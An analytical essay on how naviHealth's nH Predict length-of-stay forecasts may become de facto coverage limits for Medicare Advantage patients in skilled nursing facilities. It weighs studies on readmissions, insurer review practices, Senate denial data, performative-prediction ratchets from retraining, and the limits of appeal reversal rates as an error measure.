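### The charge that begins on day 21

The daily charge that patients in traditional Medicare pay after the first 20 days of a benefit period offers a more direct test. The charge was more than $150 in the years Werner and colleagues studied. More patients left on day 20 than on any other day, but they made up only 3.7 per cent of all patients.

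Werner and colleagues used this charge as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the length of stay but is otherwise unrelated to how patients fare. A patient who has used 8 of her 20 free days on an earlier stay will face the charge on day 13 of the new one. Among 291,134 such admissions, each free day already used shortened the new stay by about 0.3 days. They estimated from this that each day cut from a stay raised the rate of readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital by 1.5 percentage points. For hip fractures the estimate was 2.2 points, but the sample had only 1,766 patients, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.7 and 3.7.

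A readmission also ends a stay, which could make short stays look harmful when they are not. The researchers therefore also counted readmissions that happened after patients left the facility, and the estimate fell to 0.9 points per day. A more serious concern is that patients who have already used more days may be sicker. The records showed some sign of this, but the results held when the researchers compared patients with similar numbers of illnesses. They also held for patients whose earlier facility stay had ended more than 30 days before.

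A second team, McGarry, Grabowski and McWilliams, used the same charge and reached a different conclusion. *The Effect of Medicare's Skilled Nursing Facility Benefit Design* (2019) describes their design, which also compares patients who have to pay with people on Medicaid, who generally do not. They later published results from nearly 1.5 million stays between 2007 and 2015, following patients from day 15 to day 28. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reported that earlier discharge came with slightly fewer deaths, and with increases in falls and readmissions that were small enough to be due to chance.

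The researchers also wrote that leaving a week early made no difference to readmission by day 28 for 98 per cent of those who did so. No study can observe this directly, so the figure presumably comes from an average difference of about two percentage points. That difference equals the share of patients affected only if leaving early never prevents a readmission. If it prevents some and causes others, more than 2 per cent of patients are affected.

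McGarry acknowledged that his results conflict with the earlier study by Werner and colleagues. Both could be right, because the patients differed. Those in the earlier study had recently been in a facility already and had an average of 5.9 other illnesses, compared with 3.6 among all facility patients. McGarry told Home Health Care News that patients who left around day 20 in the later study seemed to be "disproportionately healthy" (*Shorter SNF Stays Could Mean More Room for Home-Based Care*, 2021), and about 30 per cent went home without any home health care. A few days probably matter more to frail patients. The later study also stopped at day 28, which leaves little time for problems to appear.

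Factors other than health also affected who left at day 20. Werner and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that Black and Hispanic patients and poorer patients were more likely to leave then, so some people may have left because they could not afford to stay.

### Home instead of a facility

Simple averages can mislead when they are used to compare patients who go home from hospital with patients who go to a facility. Werner, Coe and colleagues (2019) studied 17.2 million hospital discharges in *Patient Outcomes After Hospital Discharge to Home With Home Health Care*. Of the patients who went home, 15.8 per cent were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 17.8 per cent of those who went to a facility. After adjustment for age, illnesses and other recorded differences, going home still looked better by 1.6 percentage points.

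The researchers then compared patients who lived closer to a home health agency with those who lived closer to a nursing facility. Living closer to an agency should have little to do with a patient's health, but it made patients 3.6 percentage points more likely to go home. In this analysis, going home raised readmissions by 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 10.3. The simpler analyses had apparently favoured home because healthier patients tend to go there.

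Deaths and recovery of function did not clearly differ, although the estimate for function was too imprecise to exclude a sizeable effect either way. The extra readmissions were mainly for conditions where doctors differ over whether to admit, so some may reflect caution about patients at home. Going home saved Medicare about $4,500 per patient over 60 days, after counting the readmissions.

This result applies to patients whose destination depended on which provider was nearer. The woman with the broken hip may have needed a facility wherever she lived, and by day 17 she has already had more than two weeks of care there. She now faces a different choice, between an eighteenth day there and a first day at home.

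### Which patients gain from another day

*The Value of an Additional Day of Post-acute Care* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2023) directly connects the forecast with the benefit. The study used the growth of private plans as an instrument for length of stay, because plans that shorten their own members' stays seem to shorten everyone's stays in the same county. An extra day lowered readmissions slightly on average. The patients who benefited most were those with the longest predicted stays and those whose stays were shorter for reasons unrelated to health. The savings from fewer readmissions did not cover the cost of the extra days.

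A length-of-stay forecast may therefore contain some information about who benefits from more care. This gives an insurer a reason to be more careful about ending stays for patients with long forecasts, but it does not show that care stops helping on the day the forecast stay ends. The benefit is again an average across patients with similar forecasts.

The benefit of an extra week also depends on how much therapy the patient gets during it. *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes* found that patients in traditional Medicare received about 122 minutes of therapy a day in 2018 and most of 2019, but only 88 by the last part of the study, which ended in September 2021. Most of the research on the day-21 charge predates this drop. An extra week may now do less for a patient than it did then, or she may need more days to make the same progress.

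Very little evidence exists about patients who dispute the end of their coverage. In *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?*, Deardorff, Tominaga and colleagues (2026) followed 47 people who appealed against their discharge from one facility in California. None of the 11 who won returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 10 of the 36 who lost. But two of the winners died within 30 days, and none of the losers did. The winners were also eight years older on average, and reviewers had presumably judged their needs to be greater. The study is far too small to show whether the extra days helped, as Deardorff and colleagues acknowledge.

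### The insurers' best argument

This research gives insurers a strong case for reviewing stays. Members of private plans spend about a week less in facilities, and in the best recent study they did at least as well as similar people in traditional Medicare. Many patients left when the daily charge began, and one large study found no clear harm from it. Facilities paid by the day have little reason to send people home sooner, and many patients would rather be at home. Spending on care after hospital varies widely between regions, and SIEPR's *How Medicare can reduce waste in post-acute care*, a policy brief from economists at Stanford, finds no evidence that higher spending brings better outcomes. A plan that does not review stays will probably pay for many days that do patients little good.

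The main evidence against this view comes from the instrumental-variable studies, which suggest that some patients do worse with less facility care. But even these studies find that the extra care costs Medicare more than it saves. On balance, the research supports reviewing stays and trying to shorten some of them, but not the claim that everyone's stay can be cut without harm.

The argument is weakest when an insurer applies it to a patient whom nobody has assessed. In most of these studies, patients, families, clinicians or reviewers had some say in who left early. Suppose 100 patients are still in a facility on day 17. Thirty would do equally well at home, and leaving would raise the risk of readmission by 10 percentage points for each of the other 70. If staff send home 25 of those 30, readmissions do not rise, and researchers would correctly conclude that these early discharges were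 harmless. If the insurer instead ends coverage for all 100 and they all leave, about seven more will return to hospital. McWilliams, the senior researcher on the later copayment study, estimated that about 10 per cent of facility patients could safely leave a week earlier.

A small average effect on readmissions also doesn't settle whether Medicare should pay. Medicare may have to cover skilled care for the woman with the broken hip even if she will not improve. Readmission is a crude measure of how she is doing. If she leaves care too early and never learns to reach the bathroom alone, she may stay out of the hospital but need help for the rest of her life.

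The timing of discharge may matter for patients like her. In a study of hip fracture patients at eleven facilities, those who made moderate gains typically became independent around day 28 and risked not getting there if they left before day 21. The study cannot show that the extra days caused the recovery, and a reviewer cannot be sure on day 17 that she will follow the same course. But the reviewer can find out whether she has made progress over the past few days, how soon a therapist could visit her at home, and who would check her heel.

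## How a forecast becomes a limit inside an insurer

naviHealth told KFF Health News that its length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only". An estimate can still work as a limit if staff schedule their reviews around it, or expect the patient to leave on that date unless someone objects. It can also do so if managers judge staff by how closely their patients keep to it, or if it colours the judgement of the physician who makes the final decision.

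Most of the public evidence on how naviHealth uses nH Predict comes from journalists and from the company itself. Ross and Herman's four STAT articles (2023) drew on internal documents and on interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth gave its fullest reply in a February 2026 court brief with sworn declarations from two naviHealth managers, one of whom described how the company uses the tool. Neither account is conclusive, because the reporters spoke to only a handful of naviHealth's staff and the managers work for a defendant in the lawsuit.

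### Who can approve and who can deny

In a declaration filed by UnitedHealth Group, Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, states that about 2,300 clinicians work for naviHealth. About 1,500 are care coordinators who follow patients already in a facility, and about 460 review requests for admission. Both groups may approve care, but only a medical director, who is always a physician, may deny it.

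The other declaration is from Andrea Vogler, who oversees the medical directors' training. She says there are about 122 full-time-equivalent directors, or one for every 16 front-line reviewers, and that new directors train for eight to twelve weeks. She also says that directors review each patient's clinical information individually. The company has not said how many cases a director decides in a day, so outsiders cannot tell how long each review takes.

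Until November 2023, according to Ross and Herman, front-line staff could not approve admission for most people who already lived in a nursing home, or for patients whose dementia affected their ability to benefit from therapy. They had to send these requests to a medical director, and two current or former employees said the directors usually refused them. naviHealth rejected that description and said the cases were complex enough to need a physician. It said it changed the rule after an internal review found that front-line staff could handle more of these cases.

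### The review date

In both accounts, the forecast influences when someone next reviews a patient's case. Druga says naviHealth uses nH Predict to help set the dates on which a coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case. The coordinator is ultimately responsible for the schedule. STAT's sources went further, saying naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the tool projected.

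A forecast is a sensible basis for scheduling reviews, but the review date can affect coverage even if every reviewer is impartial. Suppose two women both stop needing daily skilled care on day 15. One has a 12-day forecast, so her coordinator reviews her case on day 10 and again on day 15. The other has a 24-day forecast and isn't reviewed until day 22, so she gets an extra week of coverage for the same needs.

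Reviewers also make mistakes, and a patient with a short forecast may face more reviews before she recovers. If each review wrongly ended coverage for 5 per cent of the patients who still qualified, a patient would have a 10 per cent chance of losing her coverage too early with two reviews and a 23 per cent chance with five.

In some of STAT's cases, the plan stopped paying very close to the forecast date. In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, nH Predict forecast 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder who was covered by another insurer that used naviHealth. That insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she could not dress or get to the bathroom without help. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member with a broken leg, had a 15-day forecast and received notice a couple of days after it ran out, when she still could not put weight on the leg.

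In another case, Gloria Bent said that naviHealth gave her a discharge date of 4 July 2022 for her husband before the facility's staff had evaluated him. The company says its policy is to run the tool after that evaluation. It dropped the 4 July date and issued its first denial on 23 July. All three cases became public because families disputed the decisions, so we cannot tell from them how often coverage ends on the forecast date.

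### The forecast as the default

A predicted discharge date can become the default simply because everyone hears it early. One naviHealth training document told coordinators to discuss the tool's predictions twice with patients and their clinicians. Coordinators were to mention the tentative discharge date at the first visit, so that a denial would not surprise the patient, and raise it again 24 to 48 hours before issuing a denial.

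According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company says it shares the tool with providers and caregivers to guide recovery planning. Several of the former employees who spoke to STAT also found it useful for understanding what patients would need. They objected to how managers applied it after UnitedHealth's Optum division bought naviHealth in 2020. They said managers pushed back when employees tried to extend care past the predicted date, and questioned whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

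Training material from soon after the purchase gave coordinators arguments to use when a facility objected to a discharge. If the patient had a feeding tube, they were to point out that tube feeding counts as skilled care only if it supplies at least 26 per cent of daily calories. This is a Medicare condition, and a nurse can check whether a patient meets it. But if a nurse said more generally that a patient was not safe to leave, coordinators were to reply that the projections came from a severity-adjusted comparison with similar patients, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

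That question treats a departure from the forecast as something the facility must explain. In the log-normal example, 38 per cent of patients still need care when they reach the mean, so needing care at that point is not unusual. On appeal, the plan, not the facility, must prove that ending coverage is correct. naviHealth's spokesperson said the document was not meant as absolute and was intended to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Reviewers need such evidence, especially from a facility that earns more by keeping the patient, but they could ask for it without mentioning the forecast.

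The clearest conflicts between forecast and need involved intravenous antibiotics. In 2021, naviHealth employees complained internally about denials for patients who still needed daily infusions, which Medicare counts as skilled care. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, described a patient with a forecast of 13.2 days whose prescription ran for another 16 days, which the plan did not cover. A naviHealth manager said the company did not know of the employees' complaints. A lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center cautioned that judging whether such denials broke Medicare's rules would require knowing all the details.

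### The 1 per cent target

Ross and Herman also obtained documents showing that coordinators' goal in 2022 was to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days nH Predict had projected. In 2023, the margin was cut to less than 1 per cent. For a 17-day forecast, 3 per cent is about 12 hours and 1 per cent is about four. If the goal had applied to each patient, a coordinator could not have approved even one day beyond the 17 days without missing it.

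The evidence suggests that the target applied to the average across patients. The 2023 document specifies a variance of "<1% overall", and STAT's reporters explain that naviHealth calculated it across patients. If the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days. One patient could therefore stay a week longer than forecast if others left early enough. *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, also calls the figure an "overall target". naviHealth's spokesperson said that the company did not apply it to any individual patient's care.

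It is unclear how many patients the average covered. The spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data. But the target appeared in one coordinator's written objectives for the year, and a staff presentation compared coordinators' monthly results with it.

Chance affects the average stay of a small group more than that of a large one. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and stays vary around them as widely as needed days do in the log-normal example. One coordinator told STAT that she had 27 patients on her list. The average stay of 27 patients would have a standard error of about 13 per cent, and a more than 40 per cent chance of exceeding the forecast by over 1 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 1 per cent would take about 4,300 patients. A 1 per cent margin might be a reasonable check on a large company's stays, but one coordinator's monthly result would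 depend mostly on chance.

The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. These make the target easier to meet. Suppose ten patients each have a 10-day forecast and one goes back to hospital on day 3. The other nine can then stay a total of 98 days, eight more than forecast, without missing the target. The 2022 document did not mention short stays, so the change from 3 to 1 per cent may have tightened the target less than it seems.

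Even an average puts pressure on decisions about individual patients. With 27 patients forecast to stay 17 days each, a coordinator has fewer than five spare days for the whole group. Approving another week for the woman with the broken hip would exceed that, unless other patients left early. If the coordinator instead refers her case to a medical director who ends coverage, those days never count against the target.

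Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and paperwork deadlines. She described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not manage the stairs at home when his projected discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask whether the facility had taught him to go up and down them sitting. Lynch thought the request was terrible, but also said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him.

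UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or rewards employees for doing so. It said it judges clinicians on many different factors. The spokesperson said supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if a coordinator missed the target, but would not judge anyone's performance on that alone. In both accounts, supervisors follow up when patients stay longer than forecast, but the accounts differ on what could happen to the employee afterwards.

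Personnel records could help to settle this. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce performance, pay and disciplinary documents for coordinators and medical directors. These records may be less informative than the patients' lawyers hope. A UnitedHealth personnel manager says the files generally give only a broad code for why someone left, such as "voluntary" or "involuntary".

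### What the medical director sees

The forecast could also influence the medical director directly. Two days before the plan issued the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records that STAT obtained. The director may have reached the same conclusion without the estimate.

Druga's declaration shows that the tool was also used in reviewing requests for admission. From 2019, front-line reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for a skilled nursing facility to a medical director. Druga does not say whether the directors read the reports. naviHealth stopped running them for these referrals in May 2023 and says it no longer uses the tool in prior authorisation.

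UnitedHealth's lawyers make a stronger claim in the accompanying brief, writing that directors decide "without relying on nH Predict" and have never relied on it to deny an admission. Druga swore that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care, and that directors apply Medicare's criteria. The two versions are close in meaning, but a director could honestly apply the criteria and still be swayed by a number in the file. Neither version makes clear whether the director sees the forecast when deciding about a continued stay.

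A completed review form might answer that question. UnitedHealth filed one with the court, but in the *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026) both sides asked to keep it sealed because it contains a patient's health information.

The other material in the file matters only if the director reads it. In 2021, employees complained that one physician kept overruling their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company did not know of this complaint and that it trains directors to read all the documents in a case.

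Experiments on diagnosis suggest that a displayed recommendation can sway professionals who are free to ignore it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge the likely causes. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians how the biased model reached its predictions did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

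Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

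The effect on coverage decisions could be smaller or larger than in these experiments. A forecast length of stay does not include a judgment on whether the patient meets Medicare's criteria, so a well-trained medical director may find it easier to set aside than a suggested diagnosis. But the clinicians in the experiments had no employer that would save money if they agreed with the model. Researchers could test this by giving medical directors identical patient files with a short forecast, a long one or none, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

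### If UnitedHealth's account is entirely true

If medical directors never look at a forecast, every denial comes from a physician who has reviewed the patient's records, which is a substantial safeguard. UnitedHealth has also offered to produce documents showing that directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. The coordinators' target would not apply to the directors.

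The forecast would still affect which cases reach a director, and when. Suppose 100 patients still qualify for coverage on their forecast date, and directors wrongly end coverage for one in five of the qualifying patients they review. If coordinators approve 80 patients themselves and refer 20, four lose coverage. If pressure to meet a target leads coordinators to refer 60, twelve lose coverage, even though the directors are just as accurate and know nothing about the forecast or the target.

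Some patients would also leave without a denial. A family that has heard "day 17" since the first week may have booked a carer and taken time off work for that date. If the patient goes home then, no physician has to decide whether she still qualified. This may be good for a patient who is ready, but a count of denials would miss anyone who left too soon.

### The Senate's denial figures

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published figures that seem to show the tool's effect. They had reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7 per cent of requests for admission to post-hospital care in 2019, and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent. Denials rose most sharply for skilled nursing facilities, where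 the rate increased ninefold.

| Share of admission requests initially denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all three facility types | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
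| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

Multiplying the denial rates by the number of requests gives about 3,000 skilled nursing denials in 2019 and about 34,000 in 2022. The staff point out that 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare.

These figures are about getting into a facility, but the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when coverage ends for patients already there. The tool also had some role in admissions. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. The company told the Senate staff that the document is wrong if it implies the tool decided admissions.

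It is also unclear when naviHealth took over this work. The Senate staff date the transfer to 2021, but Druga states that naviHealth began providing some of these services to UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. Both could be right if the company took over the work in stages. The skilled nursing rate nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020, which was before the transfer if the Senate staff's date is correct.

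Denials also rose for care in inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex medical needs. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. Together they account for about 40 per cent of the additional denials between 2019 and 2022. Something other than nH Predict probably caused much of that increase, and it may have affected skilled nursing requests too.

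UnitedHealthcare was introducing other technology in the same period. In early 2021, it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, requests were handled faster and denied more often, the latter because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Staff at the meeting also heard that a separate tool for finding relevant evidence in a patient's records had cut review times by six to ten minutes. The Senate staff did not establish how much either tool contributed to denials of care after hospital. The pandemic may also have affected denials, because Medicare relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 to May 2023, which could have changed the mix of patients whose doctors requested a place.

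Humana, the best comparison, had worked with naviHealth since 2017, but its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. Hiring naviHealth therefore does not by itself cause a rise like UnitedHealthcare's, although the two insurers may have given the contractor different instructions. CVS denied a larger share of skilled nursing requests than UnitedHealthcare every year, so UnitedHealthcare's rising rate does not prove that its later decisions were wrong. It might have approved too many requests in 2019 or denied too many in 2022.

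The Senate staff call the data troubling whether the decisions came from predictive technology or from human discretion. That is a fair reason for regulators to investigate, but the data don't show how much the tool contributed to the denials. Monthly denial rates from before and after May 2023, when naviHealth stopped running the reports for admission requests, would be more informative. That comparison would still be imperfect, because the pandemic rules ended and the Senate inquiry began in the same month.

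## Measuring errors once limits are in force

An insurer can check how often its limits are wrong by looking at how long patients stayed and how their appeals turned out. Both sources become unreliable once the limits are in force, because the limits change the stays the insurer records, and appeals cover only the denials someone contested.

### Recorded stays under a limit

If every patient leaves on the day the model forecast, the measured error is zero. It would be zero even if the model forecast 10 days for everyone, as long as everyone left on day 10. This is the extreme case of a self-fulfilling forecast, one that looks accurate because people acted on it.

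A less extreme case does more damage over time. In the log-normal example, patients need 20.4 days of care on average. Suppose each patient leaves when she stops needing care or when she reaches the limit, whichever comes first, and the insurer sets the limit at 20.4 days. The average recorded stay then falls to 15.6 days, because the limit cuts off the long stays and leaves the short ones as they were. An analyst who compares forecasts with records will conclude that the model overestimates stays by almost five days. If she retrains it on the new records and the insurer moves the limit to match, the next average is 13.3 days. With Y for the days a patient needs and L for the current limit, each retraining sets

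next limit = E[min(Y, L)]

| Model | Limit | Patients who still need care at the limit | Average recorded stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 days | 38% | 15.6 days |
| Retrained once | 15.6 days | 56% | 13.3 days |
| Retrained twice | 13.3 days | 66% | 12.0 days |
| Retrained three times | 12.0 days | 72% | 11.0 days |
| Retrained ten times | 8.4 days | 88% | 8.2 days |

No recorded stay is longer than the limit and some are shorter, so the average recorded stay is always below the limit. Each retraining on these records would therefore lower the limit again, even though patients still need as much care as they did at the start. The analyst would see each retraining as an ordinary correction of a model that had drifted.

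A model that forecasts the median behaves differently. If the insurer ends coverage at the median of 17 days, half of the recorded stays are exactly 17 days and the rest are shorter, so the recorded median is still 17 and the limit does not change. But if the limit starts at 12 days, the recorded median is 12, and the insurer will never learn from retraining the model that the limit is too low.

The analyst can avoid the ratchet by treating every stay that the limit ended as unfinished, as survival models do. When everyone has the same limit of 20.4 days, this gives the correct share of patients who need more than 5, 10 or 20 days. It cannot give the mean number of days needed, because the records don't show how much longer patients would have needed after the limit.

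No public evidence shows that naviHealth retrained nH Predict on stays that the tool had helped shorten. The example shows what could happen to any insurer that retrains a model this way.

### When retraining settles down

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because its model considers her likely to default, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of records that results from using a model with parameters θ. The usual practice of retraining then means choosing, at each step, the model with the smallest average error on the records that the previous model produced:

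θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average error on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the records it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error, when each model's error is measured on the records it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the records. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey, reports that retraining a model partly on its own output also converges if that output makes up a small enough part of the data. When predictions strongly affect outcomes, there may be no single stable model, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative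 Prediction* (2026).

A stable limit can still serve patients badly. Suppose the insurer in the log-normal example lets one patient in five, chosen at random, stay as long as she needs and holds the others to the limit. Retraining then lowers the limit from 20.4 days to about 14. At that limit, the average recorded stay is also about 14 days, so the model is calibrated and further retraining changes nothing. But patients still need 20.4 days on average, and half of them lose coverage too early.

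Even the performatively optimal model only minimises its own errors, regardless of whether the outcome is good for anyone. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an outcome becomes more likely the more strongly a model predicts it. Suppose a group has a 70 per cent chance of the outcome when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, because the chance is then 75 per cent too. But the forecast with the smallest squared error is about 83 per cent, although the outcome then happens only 77 per cent of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a smaller error because it pushes the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict.

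In 1928, long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. By contrast, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that are calibrated to the outcomes they cause. The paper also shows that these predictions can match the average outcome in every subgroup yet explain none of the variation between people, even where a different model would have predicted outcomes much better. Someone who looked only at the records might conclude that the model predicted very well and had no influence on events.

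### Harm that improves a model's score

Analysts often monitor a model by its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that this score can rise because using the model harms patients. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to reduce radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours and raises the AUROC.

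The same thing could happen with coverage. Suppose 200 patients all get an extra week of rehabilitation, and a model correctly predicts that 70 of the first 100 will learn to live independently, and 40 of the second 100. The insurer then decides to pay for the extra week only in the first group, where patients seem to have more potential. Without the extra week, only 20 of the second group become independent, so 20 people are worse off even though the model's AUROC has risen from 0.65 to 0.75.

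A calibration check would catch this, at least at first, because the model predicted that 40 per cent of the second group would become independent and only 20 per cent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting, in which the treatment, the outcome and the patient characteristic are all yes-or-no and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for each type of patient, the treatment did not change or made no difference to the outcome.

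But an insurer cannot tell from a failed check whether patients gained or lost. If the insurer had given extra care to patients at high risk of readmission and it had worked, the model would have overestimated their risk, and its AUROC would probably have fallen too. An insurer that judged the model by these scores might withdraw it while it was helping patients. If the insurer in the first example responds to the failed check by retraining, the new model will predict 20 per cent for the second group. It will be calibrated again, and its low forecast will seem to justify withholding the extra week.

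### The "90% error rate"

Appeals seem a more promising way to measure errors, because someone reviews the patient's case again. They are also the basis of the most quoted number in the dispute over nH Predict. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, the patients suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knows the tool has a "90% error rate". UnitedHealth says that medical directors, not AI, make the coverage decisions, according to Snowbeck (2026) in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*.

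The patients infer the 90 per cent figure from their allegation that internal appeals and administrative law judges reverse more than 90 per cent of denials, not from a comparison of forecasts with what patients needed. They plead this "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not know it at first hand. They also allege that more than 80 per cent of prior authorisation denials are reversed on appeal, citing a 2023 statement by Senator Richard Blumenthal.

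The alleged 90 per cent reversal rate, even if correct, does not measure how often the tool is wrong. It counts only denials that were appealed, so it leaves out everyone who accepted the decision. It also covers denials in general, including any in which the tool played no part. When a plan ends coverage during a stay, the first appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, and the patients do not mention those decisions when they give the 90 per cent figure. They also allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches an administrative law judge. If so, many reversals at that level show only that the company chose not to contest the appeal.

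The complaint also states that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, citing a study by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Those plans mostly cover people under 65 and have different rules for appeals. In Medicare Advantage, patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of denied requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024, a share 90 times as high.

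### What appeals can show about all denials

Suppose patients appeal 12 per cent of denials and win 80 per cent of those appeals. Appeals have then reversed 9.6 per cent of all denials. Nobody knows how the other 88 per cent would have fared. If all of them would have failed on appeal, the share of denials that would be reversed is 9.6 per cent, and if all would have succeeded, it is 97.6 per cent. In general, with a for the share of denials appealed and r for the share of appeals won, the share lies between

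a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

The gap between the two bounds on the error rate is 1 − a, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. More appeals would narrow it, but a larger sample with the same appeal rate would not. With the complaint's figures, 0.2 per cent of decisions appealed and 90 per cent of those reversed, the range runs from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about who appeals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would mean that unappealed denials are more often correct. But a patient who is confused, alone or very ill may have a strong case and nobody to pursue it. If unappealed denials would be reversed half as often as appealed ones, the overall share in the first example is about 45 per cent, but there is no good evidence for that assumption or any other.

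The outcome of an appeal is also an imperfect measure of whether the denial was wrong. A plan may reasonably deny a request because the hospital left out a document, then reasonably reverse the denial once the hospital supplies it. Insurers say this happens with many denials, according to Healthcare Dive. A plan may also reverse a denial for reasons unrelated to whether it was correct. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that if a plan upholds its denial of a request for care, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a reversal there lowers the plan's star rating, a quality score that Medicare publishes. If few patients appeal, a plan may benefit from denying freely and reversing whenever someone objects.

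### The Inspector General's reports

The best recent figures come from two reports that the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published in June 2026. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation facilities. Both examine admission requests that 19 insurers processed in June 2024. Those insurers had 29.3 million members, 86 per cent of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

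The last column of the table applies the formula above to the appeal rates that KFF gives.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Possible share of all denials that would be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

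For comparison, KFF found that insurers denied fewer than 8 per cent of the nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests they decided in 2024 across all kinds of care.

At least 17 per cent of the skilled nursing denials were overturned, which is a substantial share. HHS OIG concludes that some patients were initially refused care they needed, and that the unappealed denials are also a concern. This is reasonable, though Healthcare Dive reports that the investigators acknowledge they cannot tell from their data which denials were inappropriate.

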